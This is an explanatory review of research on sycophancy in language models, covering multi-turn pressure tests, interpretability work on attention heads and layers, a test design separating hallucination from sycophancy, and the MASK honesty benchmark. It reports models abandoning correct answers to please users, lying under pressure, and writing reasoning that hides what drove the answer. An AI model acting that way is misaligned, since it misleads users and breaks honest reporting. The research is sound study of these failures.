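The open models tested by Yao and colleagues partly fit this standard. Consistent with Bayes' rule, the push from a cue in the prompt depended only weakly on firmness and was larger for better sources. But no cue pushed a model away from the option the cue named, even when the source was "wrong almost every time", and a neutral mention had a clear effect although it carries no evidence. The effects of pushback after the answer fit the standard less well. If the push is the same for firm and loose answers, firm ones should flip less often, but in most of the released models they flipped almost as often as loose ones.

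*BASIL* (2025) tests models against this standard with two measures, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. The first measures how far a model shifts towards the user's view beyond what the evidence rationally supports, and the second measures how far sycophancy moves the model away from consistent Bayesian updating. It found sycophantic shifts across several models and three tasks. Their effect on rationality depended on whether a model already reacted too strongly or too weakly to new information. If it reacts too weakly, a sycophantic shift can bring its answer closer to the Bayesian one by accident.

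A model can also have good reason to change its answer when the user offers no evidence, because an objection may prompt it to check its work. Huang and Zhang tested this on arithmetic problems. Under most forms of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalculated in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pressure, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any new calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A measure that only counts how often a model changes its answer would treat both behaviours as sycophancy.

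Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users is mostly an overreaction to information in general. They tested four recent models by attributing the same false claims to different sources. Apparently credible sources, such as an expert, influenced the models far more than the user did, and the models usually sided with such a source when it contradicted the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which is evidence that the deference is not simply aimed at pleasing the reader. However, the claims had somewhat more influence when attributed to the user than to a neutral third party.

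They also found that a low sycophancy score can reflect stubbornness. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so Opus 5 was also rejecting many useful corrections. Opus 5 may have held its answers more firmly to begin with, but prompts telling a model not to be sycophantic made that same model less likely to accept both wrong suggestions and correct ones. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models).

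*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for several training and prompting methods. Its two-turn test scores yielding without support separately from justified updating. Testers should likewise include some questions on which the user supplies real evidence, and report both how often the model accepts that evidence and how often it gives in without any.

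### Pressure over many turns

Real users may object more than once. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The study started from 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A judge model recorded a collapse when the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view. The table gives the share of questions on which the tested model had collapsed by each turn.

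| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position even before the user objected. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own result is less certain. On questions that took a stereotype for granted, the same four models collapsed less often, in 20% to 62% of cases by turn 25.

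The total share of conversations in which a model collapses can rise with each turn even if repeated pressure doesn't make the model more likely to give way. A model with a constant 5% chance of collapsing at each turn would collapse in 23% of conversations within five turns and 72% within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra's chance of collapse per turn fell from about 6.5% in the first four turns of pressure to 3.7% afterwards, probably because the easiest cases had already collapsed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's roughly doubled after turn 5, from about 15% to 32%, which looks more like an effect of repeated pressure. Long conversations with neutral follow-ups would show how much of the collapse is due to length alone.

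In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", 50 times in one conversation with each of seven models (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). The share of responses that affirmed the false statement ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 4 responses out of 5,000, to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four stayed below 1.5%. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth. All seven models were old by the time the study appeared.

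Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that the researchers called this "reverberation". In GPT-3.5, it sometimes began early in the conversation and sometimes after a period of correct answers. When the researchers showed the models their own false responses in a new conversation, four of the seven models corrected every one, which suggests that many of these errors depended on the conversation rather than on missing knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false responses, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

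The low percentages in this study are compatible with the high ones from Tang and colleagues because the two studies count different things. A model that accepts a false claim once in 50 replies and then recovers scores 2% by Rodriguez and colleagues' method. A test that stops when the model first accepts the claim would count the same conversation as a complete failure, because it would end before the recovery. A tester can measure both the lapse and the recovery by running every conversation to its full length and reporting the first change of answer, the share of replies that agree with the user, and the final answer.

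## What happens inside a model that agrees with a wrong user

Suppose a model answers China to the rice question when asked plainly, but India when the user adds, "I think the answer is India". In the second case, the model may have computed the answer China and then discarded it, or the user's opinion may have kept it from reaching that answer at all.

These two accounts predict different layer readings. If the model drops the right answer, China should lead in the middle layers even with the user cue, and India should overtake it only near the top. If the model never reaches the right answer, China shouldn't lead at any layer when the cue is present. The logit lens, which reads an answer from each layer as if it were the last, can detect either pattern. But it misses information the model holds in another form, so the absence of a lead is weaker evidence than a lead that appears and then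 vanishes.

### The late-override account

The idea of a late override comes from work on false examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, with either correct or systematically swapped labels, and then a new item to classify. Predictions read from the early layers with the logit lens were similarly accurate in both cases. After a certain layer, accuracy rose with the correct labels and fell with the swapped ones. In GPT-J, a 2021 model, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

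Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples had swapped labels, and lowered it by only 1.5 points when the labels were correct. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well, while switching off the feed-forward steps had little effect. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that copy false labels from the examples. Removing five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average.

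Even with its late layers switched off, GPT-J scored about 16 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, so late copying explains only part of the drop. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, switching off the late layers improved the score by less than one point. Swapped labels also differ from a user's opinion, because a model that sees 40 reviews labelled the wrong way round has some reason to conclude that the user wants them labelled that way.

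Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the same pattern with user cues. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" in front of MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute

decision score of an option = (its raw score − lowest raw score) / (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

If options A to D have raw scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1, their decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.

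In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. They separated around layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. Without the cue, the right answer took the lead over the same layers. The right answer never gained a strong lead when the cue was present, which fits the second account better than the override suggested by the paper's title.

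Wang and colleagues then used *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Copying a state from the run without the cue into the run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. Copying in the other direction made the model agree with the wrong answer on 47% of questions. However, they copied the states at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is almost fully computed. The experiment therefore mostly replaces one answer with another and can't show where in the model the deference began.

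### Hints from authorities

Wang and colleagues also had users present themselves as beginners or experts. This made almost no difference, and they concluded that models don't represent authority internally. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite. After the answer options in US medical licensing exam questions, they added a hint that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. When the hint said that a board-certified physician favored a wrong option, Llama-3.1-8B still got 15% of the questions it had answered correctly without a hint, Qwen3-8B got 29% and Gemma-2-9B got 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

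Joswin and colleagues think the earlier study missed this because it had users state their own level of expertise and paired that expertise with questions at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing. This explanation is plausible, and Yao and colleagues also found that models give more weight to better sources.

To locate the effect, they looked for the first layer from which the hinted answer stayed ahead of the right one by at least 0.05 in probability. With the physician's hint, this was layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen. The crossover came between about half and four fifths of the way up, so a tester can't assume that a layer that matters in one model matters in another. With hints from lower-ranked people, the hinted answer typically didn't overtake the right one.

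Joswin and colleagues also trained probes to read the correct letter from hidden states in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with a hint. On the questions where Gemma adopted the physician's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after the crossover, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the right answer from the model.

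That conclusion seems too strong. When a model answers correctly, the right letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's coming answer rather than the correct one. Accuracy far below chance would then mean only that the model was about to give a different letter. The models' structure also casts doubt on the conclusion, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The hint came after the question and the options, so the hidden states for the question and options are the same with and without it, and anything the model had worked out there is still present. The hint can change only the hidden states of later tokens, including the last one, from which the model produces its answer.

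In another experiment, they recorded how the physician's hint changed the hidden state for each question, then added that change to the run without a hint. Between 63% and 82% of answers switched to the hinted one. Adding the average change over all questions did no better than adding a random change. The model may have no general signal for "trust this source", or the changes from hints for A, B, C and D may cancel out in the average.

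### Attention heads that help a model resist

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the strongest case that models register the user's error. The study compares two tasks that use different trivia questions. In one, the user proposes an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between right and wrong claims, and listed the heads with the largest differences.

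The top attention heads for the two tasks overlapped heavily in all twelve open models, which came from five companies and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The median overlap was 67%, and the range was from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Any two tasks would share some heads, but control tasks on sentiment and topic overlapped much less.

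Pandey then set the output of the shared heads to zero. Gemma-2-2B went from agreeing with wrong users 28% of the time to 81%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model contradict a wrong user, although it can judge statements just as well without them.

This result doesn't by itself show that a sycophantic model detects the error. The rise from 28% to 81% comes from claims that the intact model had rejected. Silencing the heads provides little evidence about the 28% it had accepted, which are the claims relevant to sycophancy.

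Qwen3-8B offers more direct evidence. It agreed with every wrong claim in a held-out test, but its hidden states still seem to have carried information about the error. A probe trained on those states to tell wrong users from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. However, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, the opposite of its effect in Gemma. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the true-or-false task was 50% both before and after silencing, no better than guessing, so the lack of change means little.

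In Llama-3.1-70B, disabling the shared heads by replacing their outputs with averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads served the same function. Pandey also computed the average difference in hidden states between prompts with wrong and right user opinions, then removed that direction from the hidden states. This raised agreement with wrong users from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The larger models therefore use information along this direction, even if no small set of heads is essential.

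Many of the same heads also respond to claims with no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", but they write this signal in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual claims. So a detector trained on factual errors would probably miss a model that echoes the user's tastes.

### The middle-layer peak disappears in a 70B model

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a late override in three models. At each layer, Pandey measured how far the model's final answer (agreeing or disagreeing) led its opposite, in log-odds. Pandey then averaged this lead over the replies that contradicted a wrong user and subtracted the average for the replies that agreed. If the override account is right, the difference should peak in the middle layers, where the model still favours disagreement even when it ends up agreeing, and then shrink.

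| Model | Number of layers | Largest difference | Layer of the peak | Difference at the last layer | Peak above last layer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.1 | 19 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.9 | 0% |

The peak shrinks as the models get larger, and Llama-3.1-70B has none. But the three models each come from a different family, so it isn't certain that size is the reason. Mistral's peak also comes two layers before the end rather than in the middle.

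A peak can also arise without an override. A difference of 20 could come from a lead of 12 in the contradicting replies and −8 in the agreeing ones, as the override account says, or from leads of 25 and 5. In the second case, the agreeing replies did not favour the right answer at that layer. Separate curves for the two groups would be a better test.

The result for Llama-3.1-70B is discouraging for detecting sycophancy from disagreement between layers. If a large model has no distinct stage at which it favours the right answer, a low internal consistency score can't show that it switched away from that answer.

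### The opinion arrives before the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues argue that the logit lens misses the start of the process. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on science questions that each model answered correctly when given no user opinion but wrongly when the user named a wrong option. For comparison, they also swapped the letters of two options without adding a user opinion. If the swap moves the right answer from D to B, a model that changes its answer from D to B is still correct.

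They patched the last token's hidden state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer came back:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead before patching) / (lead in the plain run − lead before patching)

The lead is the original letter's raw score minus the new letter's. If the lead is 4 in the plain run, −3 with the opinion and −0.9 after patching, then patching restores 2.1 of the 7 points lost, a recovery of 0.3.

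In Llama, patching the run with swapped letters had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. This suggests that the model retrieves its answer in layers 17 and above. Patching the run with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, so the user's opinion had reached the last token's hidden state about five layers before the model retrieved an answer. The logit lens shows nothing at that point because the opinion isn't yet in the form of an answer.

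The three studies of Llama-3.1-8B find the visible change at nearly the same depth, layer 17 in two of them and about layer 19 in the other. They differ on what leads up to it. According to Chen and colleagues, the user's opinion biases what the model retrieves, rather than making the model discard a right answer it has already found. The model retrieves the user's option in much the same way as it would normally retrieve the right one.

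Their evidence from individual attention heads supports this. Probes could read the user's answer, but not the right answer, from a group of early heads. Later heads encoded whichever answer the model went on to give. Switching off a few of the early "opinion heads" removed most of Llama's sycophancy but hardly changed its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the user's opinion was spread over more heads.

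The opinion heads did more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, or when the user described the answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

If this account is right, internal consistency, the share of layers that agree with the output, could be almost the same for sycophantic and independent answers. In Llama, the lens scores the four options about equally in the first 17 layers, and the eventual answer then scores higher than the others whether or not the user has given an opinion. If those 17 layers match the output a quarter of the time by chance and the other 14 inner layers always match, internal consistency is (4.25 + 14)/31, or about 0.59, for both kinds of answer.

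An objection that names no alternative seems to work differently. When the user only asked, "Are you sure?", the overlap with the strongest opinion heads fell to four out of ten. Several heads that mattered only in this case carried the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. This is closer to dropping a known answer, but the model had already written that answer in the conversation, so the heads may just be getting it from the text.

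Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads Pandey found respond to truthfulness and don't carry the user's opinion, because they were found by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. Both findings could then be correct: some heads would make the model more likely to give the user's answer, others would signal that the answer is false, and the output would depend on which effect was stronger. That would explain why silencing one set of heads reduced sycophancy in Llama and silencing another increased it in Gemma-2-2B. It doesn't explain the reversed result for Qwen3-8B.

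The mechanism may not be specific to users, either. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models reduced sycophancy and left most other abilities intact, but also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Measuring accuracy on plain questions can't detect this loss, because those questions contain no correction to accept. Tests of switching off opinion heads therefore also need to check whether the model still takes good advice.

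### Reading and steering sycophancy in attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, respond when a user objects to an answer without proposing another. They trained linear probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from those where it kept it. A probe on Gemma's hidden states reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and a few attention heads in the middle layers were also informative on their own. Part of this accuracy may come from the wording of the replies, since a model that gives in often starts with an apology.

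They then pushed the outputs of the most informative heads away from the sycophancy direction while the model was answering. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Some of Llama's improvement may not come from the direction itself, because pushing the heads in a random direction also lowered the share, to 42.7%. Pushing the outputs of the feed-forward steps in the same way didn't help Gemma at all, although probes there had reached 97.3%. A probe can therefore detect sycophancy well in a part of the model where changing it has little effect on behaviour.

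Genadi and colleagues also compared this direction with one that earlier researchers had found for truthfulness. The two had a slightly negative cosine similarity (−0.22 on average) and shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Steering Gemma along the truthfulness direction made its first and second answers more accurate, but the model abandoned correct answers about as often as before. Genadi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on largely separate mechanisms.

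Pandey objects that heads can be shared even if the directions differ, and that the comparison used different prompt formats for the two behaviours. The two studies may also disagree because their users applied different kinds of pressure. Pandey's users proposed an answer, while the other study's users only expressed doubt. Chen and colleagues found that these two kinds of pressure involve substantially different heads.

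### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

Most of these experiments had the model answer at once. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts first, which gives the user's opinion more time to take effect. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentence at which such a model commits itself to the user's wrong answer. The study let four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters finish their reasoning 20 times from just before a given sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is

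importance = share of correct answers without the sentence − share with it

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct without the sentence and 5 of 20 with it, its importance is 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests tidal waves as part of a wrong answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model at first favours the right answer by 5.4 in log-odds. After a sentence that refers to the village, the wrong answer leads by 2.4. In the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, 87% of sycophantic reasoning texts contained at least one anchor, most often in the first 5% to 15% of the text. Only 13% of the correct texts contained a comparably decisive sentence.

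Probes predicted these anchors from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with 55% to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 78% at the end of the anchor sentence. Duszenko concludes that agreement develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. But 68% is well above guessing, and a linear probe may miss a tendency that the model stores in another form. The prompt could make the model more likely to agree, and the reasoning could then strengthen that tendency.

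Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found such a push when they used the tuned lens to follow three open models through their reasoning in ten steps. The final layer already leaned towards the suggested answer before the model had written anything. As the reasoning went on, this lean strengthened in some cases and faded in others, and sometimes a model that had started without it developed it. The direction of each change was largely built in, because they had sorted the cases by the answers given with and without reasoning. It is more informative that the changes were gradual.

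Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, the model agreed 38.3% of the time without reasoning and 8.2% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the rate rose from 8.1% to 17.2%.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached its answer. When reasoning led a model away from the user's suggested answer, the text rarely mentioned the suggestion. When a model gave in on a factual question, the most common flaw was that the text supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the user's.

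Joswin and colleagues describe two models that followed wrong hints from a physician in different ways. Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned, with and without the hint, that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but with the hint it chose an option in which bicarbonate was raised. Qwen3-8B changed its reasoning instead. It correctly took a baby's caramel-like smell as a sign of maple syrup urine disease when given no hint, but after the hint it attributed the smell to phenylketonuria, which fitted the treatment the physician had suggested.

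### What "the model knows it is wrong" can mean

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that the model gives the right answer when nobody suggests another. Most of these studies ensure this by excluding questions the model can't answer alone. This sense describes what the model can do without a suggestion, and is compatible with both accounts of what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer.

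A stronger claim is that the hidden states distinguish a wrong user from a right one even while the model is agreeing. Pandey's probes support this for some models. The probes were trained on user claims and tested on plain statements, and their AUROCs were 0.83 to 0.85 in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These are averages, so the hidden states may not reflect the error in many individual replies. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need about 0.9 with few false alarms. The study uses "lying" only for a measurable signal and makes no claim about intent.

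The claim that the model reaches the right answer and then overrides it has the least support. The readings with authority hints fit it best, but Wang and colleagues' own curves don't show this pattern, and neither do the results for Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the patching experiments make it more likely that the user's opinion changes which answer the model retrieves.

To show an override in a particular model, a tester would have to find that the right answer leads at a middle layer while the cue is present. They would then have to disable the later components that reverse this lead and check that the model gives the right answer.

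## Telling hallucination and sycophancy apart in one test

If a user wrongly suggests India and the model answers India, the model may have followed the user or may have given that answer anyway. Sycophancy tests usually avoid this ambiguity by starting with questions the model gets right, which leaves out those it gets wrong or is unsure about. Hallucination tests usually include no suggestion from the user, so they can't detect sycophancy. A tester who runs both tests on the same questions can sort the errors by their likely source.

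### What to record for each question

1. Choose questions with one right answer and several plausible wrong ones. Fix a wrong suggestion for each question before testing any model.
2. Write five wordings of each question and ask each one twice without a cue, in fresh conversations with random sampling. Record the most common answer, whether it is right, and how many of the ten answers agree with it.
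3. Ask the same ten times with a neutral mention of the suggestion, such as "One possible answer is India".
4. Ask ten more times with a user cue, such as "I think the answer is India".
5. If the model is open, read the inner layers with and without the cue.

This takes 30 answers per question. Every condition uses the same wordings, so the conditions differ only in the added sentence. In the example below, an answer counts as stable if at least nine of the ten answers without a cue agree. That cut-off is arbitrary, so it's worth checking whether a different one changes the conclusions.

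The tester should also let the model say that it isn't sure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) allowed three replies: yes, no and uncertain. It treated a move from correct or uncertain to the user's wrong answer as a sign of sycophancy. It counted a move from correct to uncertain separately, because the model had dropped the right answer without agreeing with the user. A drawback of yes-or-no questions is that they have only one wrong answer, so if the model already gives it, the user can't suggest a different wrong answer.

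### Sorting 100 invented questions

The table shows how the results might look for one model. The second column gives the most common answer with the cue.

| Without a cue | With the user's wrong suggestion | Most plausible reading | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Still right | Neither failure | 45 |
| Stable and right | The user's answer | Sycophancy | 11 |
| Stable and right | "I'm not sure" | Lost confidence without agreement | 3 |
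| Stable and right | Another wrong answer | Disturbed by the added sentence | 1 |
| Stable and wrong | Same error, which the user didn't suggest | Entrenched error | 4 |
| Stable and wrong | The user's different wrong answer | Entrenched error, then sycophancy | 3 |
| Stable and wrong | Same error, which the user suggested | Undetermined | 5 |
| Unstable | The user's answer | Weak knowledge, influence of the cue unclear | 17 |
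| Unstable | Anything else | Weak knowledge | 11 |

A tester who saw only the answers given with the cue would find that the model agreed with a wrong user 36 times. The model gave up a stable answer in only 14 of those cases.

Even those 14 may not all be due to the user's opinion. If the neutral mention alone moves 2 of the 60 stable, right answers to the suggested one, the opinion accounts for about 9 of the 11 losses, or 15% of the 60. The sample is also small, so a raw rate of 11 in 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 30%.

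Suppose that, for the 28 unstable questions, the suggested answer is the model's top answer 8 times after a neutral mention and 17 times after the cue. The user's opinion then adds about 9 cases, or 32% of the questions, roughly twice the rate for stable answers. This is also sycophancy, but the tester can't tell which 9 of the 17 answers the opinion changed.

An ordinary sycophancy test would mix these groups. If the most common answer was right on 12 of the unstable questions, the model got 72 questions right without a cue. If it then switched to the user's answer on 5 of those 12, its overall change rate is 16 out of 72, or 22%. A model that knows less but gives in less often on what it does know could have the same rate.

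In the five undetermined cases, the model was wrong before the user gave an opinion, so it has hallucinated. The tester can check whether the user's opinion would also have swayed it by suggesting a different wrong answer. If the model keeps its original error, the error is entrenched and the model isn't yielding to the user. If it switches to the new suggestion, it is yielding as well.

Inner layers are least useful for these five cases, because the model's own error and the user's opinion favour the same answer. They may be more useful for the 11 clear losses, where if the right answer leads in the middle layers, later layers could have overridden it.

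A reasoning model's written reasoning can also help tell hallucination and sycophancy apart. Tang and colleagues found that when the reply gave in to the user, the reasoning often still contained the correct position. They take this as evidence that the model had the knowledge and chose to please the user. In those cases, the claim that it had the knowledge seems well supported. The claim that it chose to please the user is less certain, since a model can write down a position and then be persuaded out of it.

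### How MASK decides whether a model has a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation in a test of honesty. MASK contains 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition with a known truth value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test compares what the model says under pressure, what it says when asked neutrally, and the truth.

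The researchers establish the model's belief by asking about the proposition three times without pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or amount to "I don't know", they record "no belief". Because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have, they don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

The pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Another language model reads every reply and records which value of the proposition the reply asserts. A statement counts as a lie if it differs from the tested model's belief, and a belief counts as inaccurate if it differs from the truth. A model that sincerely repeats an entrenched error is therefore honest but inaccurate. The automatic pipeline agreed with hand-assigned labels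 in 86.4% of 150 cases.

The belief check can pass answers that a model gives inconsistently. Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. Three independent answers would all match in 37% of cases. If the same rate applied to the two indirect questions, all five answers would match in 17%. Some of the recorded "lies" could therefore be ordinary changes of answer. Repeating the neutral question more often would reduce the number of these errors.

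Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all released by early 2025. The table shows four of them. The last column covers replies that were neither honest nor lies.

| Model | Accurate belief | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% |

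Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest rate of lying, mostly because it rarely both had a belief and made a clear statement about it. When it did both, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A sycophancy rate has the same weakness if the tester divides by all questions, including those on which the model had no stable answer to abandon.

This also affects the study's best-known result, that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The correlation with honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, and it vanished under a stricter measure that counted a model as lying if it did so in any of ten runs. The evidence that scale doesn't make models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less honest.

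MASK's prompts give the model a motive to mislead, whereas a user cue tells the model what someone believes, so MASK doesn't measure sycophancy directly. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these could change the model's belief. A sycophancy test can't exclude evidence completely, since even "I think the answer is India" is weak evidence. But their check for whether the model holds a belief would work just as well before a user cue.

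### Why resampling the cued prompt misses sycophancy

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* what can happen when a tester leaves out the plain question. Their main method, NeuroCogMap, divides a model's hidden states into features, groups features with similar activity, and uses the groups to detect several kinds of failure. They compared it with simpler detectors, including one based on self-consistency.

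For sycophancy, this simpler detector samples several replies to the prompt that already contains the user's opinion, groups them by meaning and computes the majority share. A low share is supposed to indicate sycophancy, but the share measures only how much the replies agree once the opinion is in the prompt, not how far the opinion moved them. If the opinion moves every reply to India, the share is a perfect 1.0. If the model resists in six replies out of ten and yields in four, the share is only 0.6, although the user had less influence.

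Sun and colleagues tested the detectors on two parts of Sharma and colleagues' dataset. In "Answer", the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. In "Feedback", the user asks for comments on a text, for example after saying that they wrote it or like it. The AUROCs were:

| Model and task | Self-consistency | Likelihood of the replies | Attention to the user's opinion | NeuroCogMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
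| Gemma-2-2B, Answer | 0.651 | 0.571 | 0.647 | 0.685 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Feedback | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.646 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Answer | 0.479 | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.617 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Feedback | 0.560 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Answer | 0.519 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Feedback | 0.402 | 0.539 | 0.657 | 0.660 |

Self-consistency averages 0.53, barely better than guessing. The 0.402 for Llama means its sycophantic replies tended to be more consistent than its independent ones. The better result for Gemma-2-2B on factual questions may reflect weak knowledge, since a small model that is unsure of an answer is less consistent and easier to sway.

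The detector never compared replies with and without the cue, so these figures don't show that self-consistency is useless for studying sycophancy. Such a comparison would do extremely well in this test, but the result would be circular because Sun and colleagues used that comparison to define which replies were sycophantic. A tester who can ask the question without the cue therefore doesn't need a separate detector. NeuroCogMap could be useful when only the conversation with the user's opinion is available, but with an average AUROC of 0.66 it would make many mistakes.

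Consistency detected hallucinations better on plain factual questions than on questions about common misconceptions. On the factual questions, SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of 0.673 for Llama-3.1-8B, close to NeuroCogMap's 0.691. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, it scored 0.496 against NeuroCogMap's 0.663, as one would expect if many of those errors are entrenched.

### Whether the two failures go together

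A model is more likely to hallucinate and to be sycophantic where its knowledge is weak, because its answers there are more often wrong and easier for a user to change.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that more accurate models were less sycophantic (r = −0.73). Accuracy left almost half of the variation in sycophancy unexplained, so it is a poor substitute for measuring sycophancy directly. The more sycophantic models were also less likely to correct their own mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer (r = −0.65).

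*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the opposite when it compared six languages within each model. It measured the model's accuracy in each language, then how often the model switched to a user's wrong answer. Languages with higher accuracy tended to have more of what the study calls "True Sycophancy". Several of the correlations were statistically significant, but each was based on only six languages.

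The choice of denominator can produce a pattern like this by itself. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its correct answers in every language. If it gets 80 out of 100 questions right in English and 50 in Swahili, it loses 16 answers in English and 10 in Swahili. Sycophancy then looks more common in English if the tester divides by all questions, but equally common in both languages if they divide by correct answers.

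Sun and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that hallucinations involved larger changes in feature groups related to knowledge, while sycophancy involved larger changes in groups related to controlling behaviour. This suggests that the failures have partly different mechanisms. However, a language model sorted the groups into these categories, and the difference for sycophancy wasn't significant when they repeated the analysis on broader capabilities.

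### Fewer invented references, but more flattery?

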